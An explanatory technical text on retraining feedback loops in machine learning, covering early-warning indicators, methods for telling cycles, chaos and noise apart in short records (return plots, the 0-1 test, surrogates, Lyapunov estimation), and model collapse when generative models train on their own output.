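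In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each indicator by the chance that it ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On daily temperatures, autocorrelation scored 0.48 and variance 0.32, so variance tended to rise more consistently in the hives that survived. Average temperature scored highest, at 0.57, though ten hives are too few to rank the indicators reliably. In simulations of a colony moving towards collapse, one year of data never gave a lasting significant signal, however often they sampled it. Signals became significant only after about 1,600 days.

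### False warnings and missing warnings

Variance depends on the noise as well as on b. If a platform halves its training sample, the variance of both the sampling noise and the model's fluctuations doubles. Increasing b from 0.5 to 0.79 would also double the variance of the fluctuations. Autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases because the amount of noise doesn't affect it.

Persistent changes in the environment do affect it. Suppose the noise itself has an autocorrelation of φ, perhaps because public interest in a topic lasts for several weeks. The lag-one autocorrelation of the models is then

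(b + φ)/(1 + bφ)

With no feedback and φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation is 0.9. Swapping b and φ does not change this autocorrelation or those at any other lag, so a loop with b = 0.8 and φ = 0.5 is indistinguishable from one with b = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, however long the record. Only a known shock separates them, because its effect dies away at the rate b. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly persistent noise in their hives and consider it one reason for the poor results.

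*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals without ever undergoing a critical transition. False positives also occur in financial markets, but less consistently. According to *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, variability rose strongly before every known crash examined, but seven other strong rises led to no crash. The crashes showed no critical slowing down, so the variability probably had another source.

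Stability can also disappear without warning. If a redesign of the home page moves b from 0.6 to 1.2 overnight, there is no gradual approach to detect. Even if b jumped only to 0.99, which leaves the loop stable, the variance would take about 34 retrains, or 16 months at one per fortnight, to get halfway to its new level. A single large shock can also push a loop from one stable point to another while b stays the same.

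Cutoffs are a particular danger in retraining loops because a loop can reach one with no sign of slowing down. Suppose that b is 0.3 as long as a prediction stays below 0.5, where people's behaviour changes abruptly. If outside drift moves the stable point from 0.40 to 0.49, the variance and autocorrelation stay the same, because the slope of the retraining map is the same at both points. Repeating the pre-launch plot of scores around each cutoff would give a better warning.

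*Entropy Collapse* (2025) models the loss of diversity in systems that learn from their own output as an abrupt transition, and concludes that warnings based on critical slowing down cannot apply within its class of models. However, abruptness alone doesn't rule out a warning. Scheffer and colleagues describe a type of tipping point called a fold, where a stable state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one. In continuous models, critical slowing down always precedes a fold. Whether a self-consuming loop gives any warning therefore depends on how it loses stability.

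### No test on real retraining loops

No published study appears to have tested these indicators, or newer detectors, on the records of a deployed machine-learning system. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports earlier and more accurate detection than the classical indicators across 14 systems, but these come from climate science, engineering and biology. The closest work is *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which draws on research into recommender feedback loops, ecology and finance. It compares warnings at equal false-alarm rates, which is the right approach because an indicator can otherwise look good by raising the alarm often.

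A real test would need many loops, including some that came close to instability but stayed stable, and few organisations run enough separate loops. A team can still estimate the error rates for its own system by simulation, but those rates are only as reliable as its assumptions about users and noise. Until better evidence exists, a rising variance or a strengthening alternation is a reason to apply a small known shock and measure the recovery, but it is not enough to conclude that the loop is about to fail.

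## Telling a cycle, chaos and noise apart

A model that swings up and down at every retrain may be in a two-step cycle, in chaos, or in a stable loop that noise keeps disturbing. A larger training sample reduces the swings in a stable loop but does not stop a cycle, and an operator can forecast a cycle but not chaos.

Three simulated records of 26 models, a year of fortnightly retrains, show how hard the cases are to separate:

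- The noisy cycle alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, with independent random noise of up to 0.1 either way.
- The chaotic record is Piliouras and Yu's market at an influence of 14, from retrain 2 to retrain 27, without noise.
- The autoregressive record is a stable loop around 0.7 with a multiplier of −0.8. Random noise of up to 0.12 either way disturbs every retrain.

| Record | First ten models |
|---|---|
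| Noisy cycle | 0.82, 0.42, 0.95, 0.45, 0.87, 0.55, 0.91, 0.40, 0.87, 0.57 |
| Chaos | 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, 0.88, 0.33 |
| Autoregression | 0.92, 0.53, 0.81, 0.58, 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.57, 0.68, 0.59 |

### Plotting each model against an earlier one

A return plot puts each value on the horizontal axis and the next value on the vertical axis. A settled loop gives one spot, and a two-step cycle gives two. If a fixed rule determines each value from the previous one alone, the points lie on a curve, even if the sequence looks random. Noise gives a cloud, which slopes if neighbouring values are correlated.

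On these records the plot is less helpful than it sounds. The chaotic models alternate between a high and a low band, so their points form two groups, much like those of the noisy cycle. The remedy is to plot every second model. These are the low models of the chaotic record, sorted by size, each with the low model that followed it two retrains later:

| Low model | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
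|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next low model | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The values in the second row fall smoothly to 0.30 and then rise again. Twelve points are enough to show this bend, which chaos requires. For the noisy cycle, the same plot is a shapeless cloud of points.

Forecasting can quantify this impression. The forecast for each low model's successor is the successor of the other low model closest to it. The score is the root-mean-square forecast error divided by the standard deviation of the values being forecast. Values in random order score about 1.4 on average, because each forecast is then just another random draw. The chaotic record scores 0.5, the noisy cycle 1.9, and every second model of the autoregressive record 1.5.

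Noise can easily hide the curve. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the spread of the low models, would raise the chaotic score to roughly 1.2, because the curve is steep in most places and roughly doubles any error in the earlier value. The curve also blurs if the next model depends on more than one number, such as several segment averages. Plotting against two or three earlier values can restore it, but a short record leaves most of that larger space empty.

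### Looking for a cycle in the spectrum

The power spectrum splits a record into regular waves and gives the strength of each. A two-step cycle appears as a spike at half a wave per retrain, the highest frequency that a record with one value per retrain can show. A four-step cycle adds a spike at a quarter of a wave per retrain.

The autoregressive record also has a peak at half a wave per retrain, because its models tend to alternate. This peak is a hill, but with a multiplier of −0.8 it drops to half its height within 0.036 waves per retrain. A record of 26 models can only separate frequencies at least 1/26, or about 0.038, apart, so the hill looks like a spike. With ten years of records, the drop to half height would span about nine separate frequencies.

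Correlation over long gaps gives the same information more simply. In a true cycle, high models stay on the even retrains, or on the odd ones, indefinitely. In the autoregressive loop, noise gradually disrupts this alternation. The expected correlation between models ten retrains apart is 0.92 in the noisy cycle and 0.11 in the autoregression.

A spike in the spectrum does not show that retraining caused the cycle, because a seasonal environment produces one too. The spectrum also cannot identify chaos, because it does not distinguish chaos from most noise. Gottwald and Melbourne (2009) explain in *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos* that the spectrum of regular motion consists of separate peaks, while the spectrum of a large class of chaotic systems is above zero at every frequency. Most noise also has a spectrum that is above zero at every frequency.

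### Counting patterns and repeats

Permutation entropy depends only on the order of the values, not their size. With patterns of length three, the values from any three consecutive models fall in one of six orders, such as lowest-highest-middle. If p is the share of triples with a given order, the entropy is the sum of −p·ln p over all the orders, divided by ln 6 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A steady climb gives 0, and independent noise gives 1 in a long record.

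The table compares the three records on this measure, on the correlation between neighbouring models and on the forecast error for every second model.

| Record | Correlation between neighbours | Permutation entropy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy cycle | −0.89 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| Chaos | −0.86 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Autoregression | −0.71 | 0.86 | 1.5 |

Permutation entropy gives the cycle and the chaos the same score. Both records always alternate between rising and falling, so the same four orders appear about equally often in each. The autoregressive record falls twice in a row on two occasions. Only the forecast error separates the chaos from both the cycle and the autoregressive record, but it cannot separate the cycle from the autoregressive record.

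Longer patterns contain more information but need much more data. *Hysteresis in a Solar Activity Cycle* (2011) recommends lengths of five to seven for detecting changes in a system. Five values have 120 possible orders, but a year of fortnightly models contains only 22 runs of five. The measure is sensitive to noise even in long records. In *The permutation entropy rate equals the metric entropy rate*, it closely followed the Lyapunov exponent of a simple chaotic map on 100,000 points or more, but when the data contained noise, the noise dominated the result.

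A recurrence plot is a square grid with one row and one column for each model. It has a dot wherever the row's model and the column's model are nearly equal. A cycle gives long unbroken diagonal lines, because two similar models have similar successors indefinitely. Chaos gives short diagonals that end when the successors of two similar models diverge, and independent noise gives mostly isolated dots. In the chaotic record, the models at retrains 9 and 23 are both about 0.59, and their next four successors also match to within 0.01. In a record that alternates strongly between two bands of values, chance matches also form diagonals, so the threshold for "nearly equal" has to be much smaller than the width of each band.

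### The 0-1 test

Gottwald and Melbourne's 0-1 test turns a record into a walk across a plane and measures how far the walk gets. Regular motion keeps the walk within limits, while chaotic motion makes it wander like a random walk. For a record φ(1), …, φ(N), the steps are:

1. Pick a number c at random between π/5 and 4π/5. Gottwald and Melbourne avoid values near 0 and π, where the walk can resonate with the record.
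2. Compute the position of the walk after n steps: p(n) is the sum of φ(j)·cos(jc) for j from 1 to n, and q(n) is the same sum with sine.
3. For each gap n up to N/10, average the squared distance between positions n steps apart. Subtract m²·(1 − cos nc)/(1 − cos c), where m is the average of φ, to remove an oscillation that the average causes.
4. Calculate the correlation between this corrected distance and n. Call it K for that c.
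5. Repeat for 100 values of c and take the median.

A K near 0 indicates regular motion and a K near 1 indicates chaos. Gottwald and Melbourne (2009), in *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos*, prove that, with probability one, the limit of K is 0 for periodic motion and 1 for sufficiently chaotic motion. The test works without reconstructing the system's hidden state, but it doesn't give the size of the Lyapunov exponent, as *A New Test for Chaos* states.

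The proof covers deterministic systems, and noise also produces a random walk. For the noisy cycle, at the middle value c = π/2, the expected squared distance after n steps is

0.04 × (1, 2, 1, 0, repeating) + 0.0033n

The repeating part comes from the cycle and the growing part from the noise. With 100 points, the growing part is still small and K is about 0.34, but with 1,000 points K rises to about 0.96. More data therefore makes a noisy cycle look more chaotic. A long autoregressive record also gives a K near 1.

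A year of fortnightly retrains is too short for the test, because the N/10 rule leaves two gaps and a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1. Detecting chaos close to its threshold takes especially long records. Gottwald and Melbourne found a K of 0.027 from 2,000 noise-free points of a weakly chaotic map, although K rose as they added data.

### Estimating the Lyapunov exponent from a record

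The Lyapunov exponent of a known map is an average over its slopes, but an operator has only one trajectory and no twin. The usual solution is to wait until the record returns close to an earlier state, and to treat the two stretches that follow as twins. Rosenstein, Collins and De Luca (2001), in *A practical method for calculating Lyapunov exponents from small data sets*, provide free software for a version they first published in 1993. It works as follows:

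1. Describe the system's state at each time by a short list of consecutive values.
2. Find the nearest other state for each one, excluding states from about the same time.
3. Follow each pair forward and record the distance between them after k steps.
4. Average the logarithm of these distances over all pairs and plot it against k. The slope of the straight part is the largest exponent.

For example, the closest returning pair among the chaotic record's low models is the models at retrains 9 and 23, which differ by 0.0019. The gap grows to 0.0026 after two retrains and 0.0057 after four, a threefold increase. That gives an exponent of 0.27 per retrain, compared with a true value of about 0.3. The method averages over many such pairs because a single pair can easily give a wrong estimate.

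Noise limits how close two states can appear. If noise alone separates most pairs by 0.07, and the low band is less than 0.4 wide, a gap can grow only about fivefold before it fills the band. With an exponent of 0.3, this growth takes five retrains. Pure noise can also give a positive slope, because two values that are close by chance usually have unrelated successors, so the average gap jumps at the first step. A team should look for steady growth over several steps and ignore a single jump followed by a flat line.

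### Comparing the record with surrogates

All of these tests need a comparison, because coloured noise, whose values are correlated over time, can look like chaos on most of them. The team therefore generates surrogate data, which are artificial records that share the real record's basic statistical properties but are otherwise random, and applies the same test to each.

Schreiber and Schmitz's *Surrogate time series* describes the standard hypothesis that a linear process driven by Gaussian noise produced the data, and that the measurement may have distorted them. The autoregressive loop is one such process. The surrogates keep the original values and the strength of every wave in the spectrum, but randomise the timing of the waves. Their *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* shows that a common one-step method gets the spectrum slightly wrong and so detects nonlinearity that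 isn't there. Their method repeats the adjustment until the values and the spectrum both match closely.

*A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) gives the number of surrogates needed at significance level α as 1/α − 1 for a one-sided test and 2/α − 1 for a two-sided one, or 19 and 39 at the 5% level. In a one-sided test, the team rejects the hypothesis if, for example, the real record has a lower forecast error than all 19 surrogates. The team has to choose the test statistic before looking at the result, because adjusting it to the real record makes the comparison unfair.

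Schreiber and Schmitz stress that a rejection indicates nonlinearity, not necessarily determinism, and chaos is only one possible cause. A redesigned home page or a change in the amount of noise can also lead to rejection, because surrogates of this type behave the same way throughout. Irregular bursts don't necessarily indicate complicated dynamics either. Schreiber and Schmitz generated bursts by cubing the values of an ordinary autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and the surrogates reproduced them. A business metric that responds steeply to predictions could show similar bursts even when the retraining loop is quiet.

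For records with a strong rhythm, it is more useful to ask whether a noisy cycle could explain them. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* describes surrogates made by cutting the record into cycles and shuffling them. *Surrogate Test to Distinguish between Chaotic and Pseudoperiodic Time Series* uses a related hypothesis, that the states in one cycle are largely independent of those in earlier cycles. Retraining loops often violate this assumption, because noise in one model affects its successors. In Piliouras and Yu's market at an influence of 11, each pass through the stable two-step cycle multiplies a deviation from it by −0.57. Shuffling would remove this dependence between cycles, so the test could reject a noisy cycle that would be perfectly regular without the noise.

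*A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito, 2020) combines several of these tools in a fixed order. Its program compares the record's permutation entropy with that of surrogates and stops if the record looks random. Otherwise it removes noise and applies a modified 0-1 test. On simulated records of 10,000 points, it correctly classified all 100 chaotic records from the logistic map, a standard one-variable example, and all 100 from a period-doubled map, even with measurement noise at 40% of the signal's standard deviation. It did much worse on a map repeatedly disturbed by random shocks, where it detected the randomness in 55 of 100 records without measurement noise and in 3 of 100 with a little. A retraining loop is more like this last case, since sampling noise enters the model itself, not just its measurements.

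### What a few dozen models can support

Most of these tests need more data than retraining produces at the rate Farina and Perdomo estimate, a few dozen deployments a year. According to *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023), the number of points needed to estimate Lyapunov exponents with traditional methods grows roughly as 10 to the power D, where D is the dimension of the set on which the system moves. With fortnightly retraining, a loop with D = 2 would need about four years of records, and one with D = 3 about 38 years. *Chaotic time series Part I*, a review of the older methods, concludes that fields with annual data, such as economics and epidemiology, need better methods before anyone can establish chaos with any certainty.

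Newer methods need fewer points, but still more than a platform has. Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, train a predictor on the record and measure how fast its error grows as it forecasts further ahead. On four one-variable maps, 450 points were enough for an almost perfect match with the true exponents, but a platform that retrains fortnightly would take 17 years to produce that many models. Accuracy collapsed when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below about 27 decibels, where the noise is about 4.5% of the signal's standard deviation. *Topological Feature Extraction of Scanty Time Series Data* (2026) trains a classifier for sparse and irregularly sampled records on the shapes that the data form. These shapes overlap and repeat for periodic records and scatter for chaotic ones.

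*Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise* (Choi, Chanu and Park, 2026) reports the most promising recent result on short records. The method uses a neural network with fixed random connections and trains only its output layer. From the values up to time t, the network predicts the change from t + 1 to t + 2. The method classifies a record as chaos if the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes is above 0.5, and as noise otherwise. With only 100 points, it correctly classified all seven simulated chaotic systems and all six kinds of simulated noise. Of six measured records treated as chaotic, it classified five correctly with 100 points and four with 200.

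But this criterion would probably mislead someone who applied it to an alternating retraining loop. The method separates chaos from noise and has no category for cycles. The noisy cycle would score about 0.96, because its next change is nearly always predictable. For an autoregression with multiplier b, the best possible forecast explains a share of the change equal to

b²(1 − b)/2

This is only 0.04 at b = 0.9, so the method handles slow, drifting noise well. At b = −0.8 it is 0.58, above the threshold, so the method would classify a stable loop as chaotic once its multiplier fell below about −0.75. None of the six kinds of noise that Choi and colleagues describe is a strongly alternating autoregression like this one.

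Recording metrics more often does not solve the problem. Hourly readings over a year give 8,736 points, but the platform still retrains only 26 times, and each model stays fixed for two weeks. A test on the hourly data would mostly detect users' daily rhythm. Sampling too finely can also hide chaos. Gottwald and Melbourne obtained a K near 0 from 100,000 closely spaced points of a chaotic system, and a K near 1 from 5,000 points spaced ten times further apart. Hourly readings do help measure each model's effect more precisely, which reduces noise on a return plot.

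Separate copies of the loop add real retrains. If a company trains an independent model for each of 40 cities, one year gives 1,000 pairs of successive models. The company can put these pairs on a single return plot, but it first has to check that the cities respond to predictions in the same way.

### Running twins in a simulator

Toker and colleagues point out that researchers can determine with certainty whether a system is chaotic only in a computer model without measurement noise, because they can run it repeatedly from nearly identical starting points. A team can build such a model of its own retraining loop. The model needs a rule for how people respond to predictions, the team's actual training procedure, and any limits or cutoffs. The response rule is the hardest part, and the best way to estimate it is to randomly perturb live predictions.

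1. **Check the simulator against the record.** Simulate several hundred records of the same length as the real one, with realistic noise. The real record's correlations, return plot and forecast error should look typical of the simulated ones. Predicting the next model accurately is not enough, because small errors in the response rule can change the long-run behaviour.

2. **Test it on something new.** The simulator should reproduce the recovery from a known shock, or a later stretch of the record that the team did not use to build it.

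3. **Start a twin.** Let one copy run until its early movements have died out. Then duplicate it and change the model slightly, by a distance d₀ such as one millionth. Each copy must generate its own data from its own predictions, but both should use the same random numbers, so that only the initial difference can drive them apart.

4. **Measure and reset.** After k retrains, record the new distance d and move the twin back to distance d₀ from the first copy, in the same direction. Without resets, the gap would soon reach the width of the permitted range and stop growing. After m rounds, the exponent is approximately

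λ = (1/mk) × the sum of ln(d/d₀) over the m rounds

5. **Repeat with other plausible settings.** In Piliouras and Yu's market, the exponent is negative at an influence of 11 and positive at 14. If the record is consistent with any influence between these values, a single simulated exponent is of little use. The team should run the twins for many settings that fit the record, and from several starts, and report how often the exponent is positive.

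In a cycle, the gap between the twins can shrink at one retrain and grow at the next, so the team should estimate a negative exponent by comparing them only after each full cycle. In *Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham (2026) apply this principle to collections of short runs when the equations are unknown. They match the forecast horizon to the cycle length and accept an estimate only if it agrees across several starting times. On the logistic map, they recovered 92 of 112 negative exponents with an average error of 0.025, using 5,000 runs for each setting. They also note that cutting up one long record of a fully settled cycle doesn't work, because it contains no decaying deviations to measure.

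The team can also use the simulator to find out which tests are worth running on the real record. It generates a thousand one-year records each from a noisy cycle, a chaotic loop and a stable loop, and counts how often each test gives the right answer. If a test is right only slightly more often than chance, the team should give its result on the real record almost no weight.

A positive exponent proves only that the simulator is chaotic. It is stronger evidence that the real loop is chaotic when the simulator matches the record closely and few other explanations match the record equally well.

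### From observation to next test

| Observation | Likely regime | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Return plot closes in on one spot | Settling | Estimate the loop multiplier |
| Two tight groups, and the rhythm never slips | Two-step cycle, or a seasonal environment | Start simulated twins in opposite phases and see whether they stay apart |
| Alternation that weakens or changes phase over long gaps | Stable loop with a multiplier near −1, disturbed by noise | Apply a small known shock and measure the recovery |
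| Every second model follows a bent curve, with a forecast error below that of all surrogates | Possibly chaos | Calculate the exponent with simulated twins |
| Shapeless cloud, with forecasts no better than for shuffled data | Noise, or motion too complicated for the record to reveal | Compare the changes with those between copies trained on separate samples |
| K near 1, but surrogates score the same | No evidence of chaos; coloured noise is sufficient | Fit an autoregression and check the size of its multiplier |
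| Surrogate test rejects, but no curve is visible | Nonlinearity, outside drift or changing noise | Look for redesigns, seasons and changes in sample size, then repeat the test on a stable period |
| Simulated exponent changes sign between plausible settings | Undecided | Measure the users' response more precisely with random perturbations |

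## Generative models trained on their own output

A self-consuming loop is a retraining loop in which a generative model's own outputs are included in its next training set. It can arise by accident, when a company collects web pages that earlier models wrote, or on purpose, when real data run short. The loop usually loses variety or drifts from the real data, but it seldom cycles, because a cycle requires overshooting and generative training works by imitation. A phrase that is too common in one model's output will be about as common in the next model's. The loop multiplier is therefore close to +1, and deviations persist unless real data reduce them.

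With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each generation would imitate the previous one perfectly, so retraining would leave any model unchanged. Real training sets are finite, so each generation adds a small error that carries over to the next. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this process as a random walk of the model's parameters.

### Refitting a normal distribution

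Suppose the model is a normal distribution. In each generation, a program draws n samples from it, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the mean and variance of the next distribution. The sample variance is correct on average, but in any one generation it is the current distribution's variance multiplied by a random factor, 1 + e, where e has mean 0 and variance 2/(n − 1).

These factors multiply over the generations, so it is easier to follow the logarithm of the variance. For small e,

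ln(1 + e) ≈ e − e²/2

The average of e is 0 and the average of e² is 2/(n − 1), so the log variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation on average. With n = 100, the drop is 0.0101 per generation, and the variance halves in roughly 70 generations (0.693/0.0101).

Individual runs differ widely. After 70 generations, more than a quarter of them still have a larger variance than at the start. After 1,000 generations, only about 1% do, and the typical variance is less than a twenty-thousandth of the original. The average variance over all runs never changes, because a few runs with very large variances offset the many that have collapsed.

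*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that, at any fixed sample size, the variance converges to zero with probability one, while the average squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. That average again depends on the rare runs with large variances. In a typical run, the mean takes random steps that shrink along with the variance, and it eventually stops moving. For large n, the mean ends more than about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began in half of all runs. A larger sample slows this drift but hardly changes how far the mean ends up from its starting point.

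Biased sampling speeds up the loss of variance. Many generators are biased toward typical outputs because these look better. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) model this bias by shrinking the variance before each round of sampling. The table shows how many generations the variance takes to halve.

| Samples per generation | Faithful sampling | Variance cut by 10% before sampling |
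|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 69 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 7 |

With large samples, the bias accounts for almost all of the loss, and collecting more samples doesn't reduce it.

Neither process produces a cycle. The factor that multiplies the variance doesn't depend on the current variance, so nothing pushes the variance back up when it gets low. Neither process is chaotic either, because if two copies started with slightly different variances and used the same random numbers, the ratio between their variances would stay the same.

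### Collapse in language and image models

Shumailov and colleagues call the degeneration of generative models trained on their own output "model collapse". In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, which contain rare events. In late collapse, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

Rare events disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a phrase is so rare that a training set contains it once on average. Even if the model copies its data perfectly, the phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from the next training set, and after that it can never return. It has an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth generation.

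Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. From each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that set and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text when no original data was kept, but only slightly worse when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with beam search, a method that favours likely sequences, so the experiment included both sampling error and the narrowing in the last column of the table.

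Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in three kinds of loop:

- **Only synthetic data.** Generated faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger in each generation, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. Biased sampling kept the digits legible, but their variety fell faster.
- **Synthetic data plus a fixed set of real data.** Quality and variety still declined, but more slowly.
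- **Synthetic data plus fresh real data in every generation.** With enough fresh data, quality and variety did not decline, and the starting model no longer mattered.

### What real data change

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Quentin Bertrand and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and real data stay in the mix. Their condition is

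r(1 + Lε/α) < 1

where r is the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data. The distance between the model's output and the real data is ε, the curvature of the loss is α, and L limits how much that curvature changes when the data change. With a perfect first model, the condition allows any r below 1. If Lε/α is 0.25, r must be below 0.8, which means that at most 44% of the training set can be synthetic. The condition covers only small deviations, and loops that break it may still be stable.

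This seems to conflict with the finding that fixed real data only delay the decline. Later work led by Alemohammad, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), largely resolves the conflict by showing that models trained with fixed real data do get worse than the first one, but the decline levels off. But mixing in the original data does not always prevent collapse. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes a model of human motion that collapsed after 50 generations of such mixing, producing motions that no longer matched its text prompts or obeyed the laws of physics.

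The early experiments also discarded old synthetic data at each step, which few organisations would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors stay bounded if new synthetic data are added to the existing pool instead of replacing it. When a normal distribution is refitted to n new samples that replace the old data, the expected squared error of its mean grows by 1/n each generation, measured in units of the original variance. With n = 100, it reaches 1 after 100 generations. The review *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) reports the same linear growth of test error in a fully synthetic loop.

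If each generation adds n samples to the pool, the samples added in generation t are only a share 1/t of it. They move the mean by 1/t as much, and the squared errors add up to

(1/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64/n

The error therefore never grows to more than 1.64 times that of the first model.

Increasing the sample size each generation can limit the loss of variance even without real data. If it grows as 100, 400, 900 and so on, the log variance of the normal distribution falls by only about 0.016 in total. More complicated models may need faster growth. For a simple diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) requires the sample to grow with the fourth power of the number of generations.

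### Hardt's results for unlimited data

Hardt calculates how quickly real data pull a language model back when samples are unlimited. Let g be the generated share of the training data, P* the real distribution of the next word in a given context, and P(t) the current model's distribution. A model that fits its data perfectly becomes

P(t+1) = (1 − g)·P* + g·P(t)

so the gap to the real distribution follows the linear loop, with g as its multiplier. Suppose a word should follow a certain phrase 2% of the time, but the first model predicts 5%. With g = 0.9, the prediction falls to 3.05% after ten rounds.

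If the fresh share changes over time, the gap closes if and only if the fresh shares add up to infinity or at least one round uses only fresh data. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and the gap only shrinks toward half its initial size.

The gap closes much more slowly if the pool keeps all old data, because each batch of real data is a smaller part of the pool than the last. Hardt shows that if a fixed fraction f of every addition is fresh real data, the gap shrinks roughly as t to the power −f. The table compares four cases, the last of which starts with a pool as large as each later addition.

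| Fresh data | Gap left after 10 rounds | Gap left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of every training set | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … of the training set | 9% | 1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … of the training set | 55% | 50% |
| 10% of every addition to a pool that keeps everything | 81% | 66% |

In the last case, closing half the gap takes about 1,500 rounds. Keeping old data therefore protects the model against sampling error but makes it slow to correct a bad start.

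These results don't contradict the experiments on collapse, because unlimited samples remove the sampling error. With no fresh data at all, Hardt's model stays exactly where it is, while the normal distribution with finite samples loses its variance. If the program that refits the normal distribution draws a share g of its n samples from the current model and the rest from the real distribution, both effects appear. The mean then behaves like the earlier noisy loop, with g as its multiplier, and its typical error is about

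1/√(n(1 − g²))

in original standard deviations. With n = 100 and g = 0.9, this is 0.23, compared with 0.10 for a model that learns from 100 real samples. A small amount of real data stops the unlimited drift, but the model remains less accurate than one trained on real data alone.

Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *FORTIFAI*. They fine-tuned language models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added an equal-sized block of new human text, so the real share fell from 100% to about 15%. The first stage used only real data, so Hardt's formula would predict no gap at any stage. But the models degraded, and did so reliably by the sixth stage. The probable causes are finite samples, imperfect fitting and a preference for likely text. The researchers delayed the failure by excluding from the loss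 any word the model already predicted with high confidence, which let the models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

### Replaying the same random numbers

A software setting can cause a much faster collapse. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia passages, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Liu and Han measured variety as the fraction of unique four-word sequences.

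vLLM, the software used to generate the texts, chooses each word by dividing the probability of every word in the vocabulary by a separate random number and picking the word with the highest result. If the user sets one seed for a whole batch, every text gets the same random numbers at the same position. A word with a very small random number then appears at that position in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the word more likely, and if the next generation uses the same seed, vLLM picks it in even more texts.

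The table shows the variety left after three generations, from starting values of 0.98 or higher.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all texts, the same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One for all texts, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A separate one for each text, the same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A separate one for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

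The fast loss occurs only when all texts share the same random numbers and every generation reuses them. Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 under these conditions, but stayed at 0.98 or above with separate, new seeds. Giving each text its own seed prevents the loss but does not repair a model that has already collapsed. After Liu and Han switched a collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B to separate seeds, its most common opening phrase still began 46% of its texts.

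A simplified model of theirs explains the speed. Let p be a word's probability and x its random number. The word then appears in a share of texts equal to

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose x is 0.1 and fine-tuning raises p all the way to w. A word that starts at 5% rises to 15%, then 57%, then 93%. A word that starts below about 2.7% dies out. At this threshold, the multiplier is about 3.7, so the loop is unstable there. But w always rises with p, so p moves steadily towards 0 or 1 without overshooting. The instability produces runaway growth up to a limit, without a cycle or chaos.

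Liu and Han ran most settings only once, and the effect disappeared in the two models they tested at a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling less random. They also found the same seed pattern in a published experiment on Gemma-2-27B. In one round of that experiment's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. A team that sees variety collapse within a few generations should therefore check its seeds before blaming the feedback loop.

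### Models that train on each other

Web data contain the output of many models, so one company's errors can reach another's training set. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study networks in which each model learns from real data and a weighted mixture of other models' outputs. They multiply each weight by a factor that measures how strongly the receiving model amplifies errors, and collect the results in a matrix. If all the matrix's eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, the network returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance.

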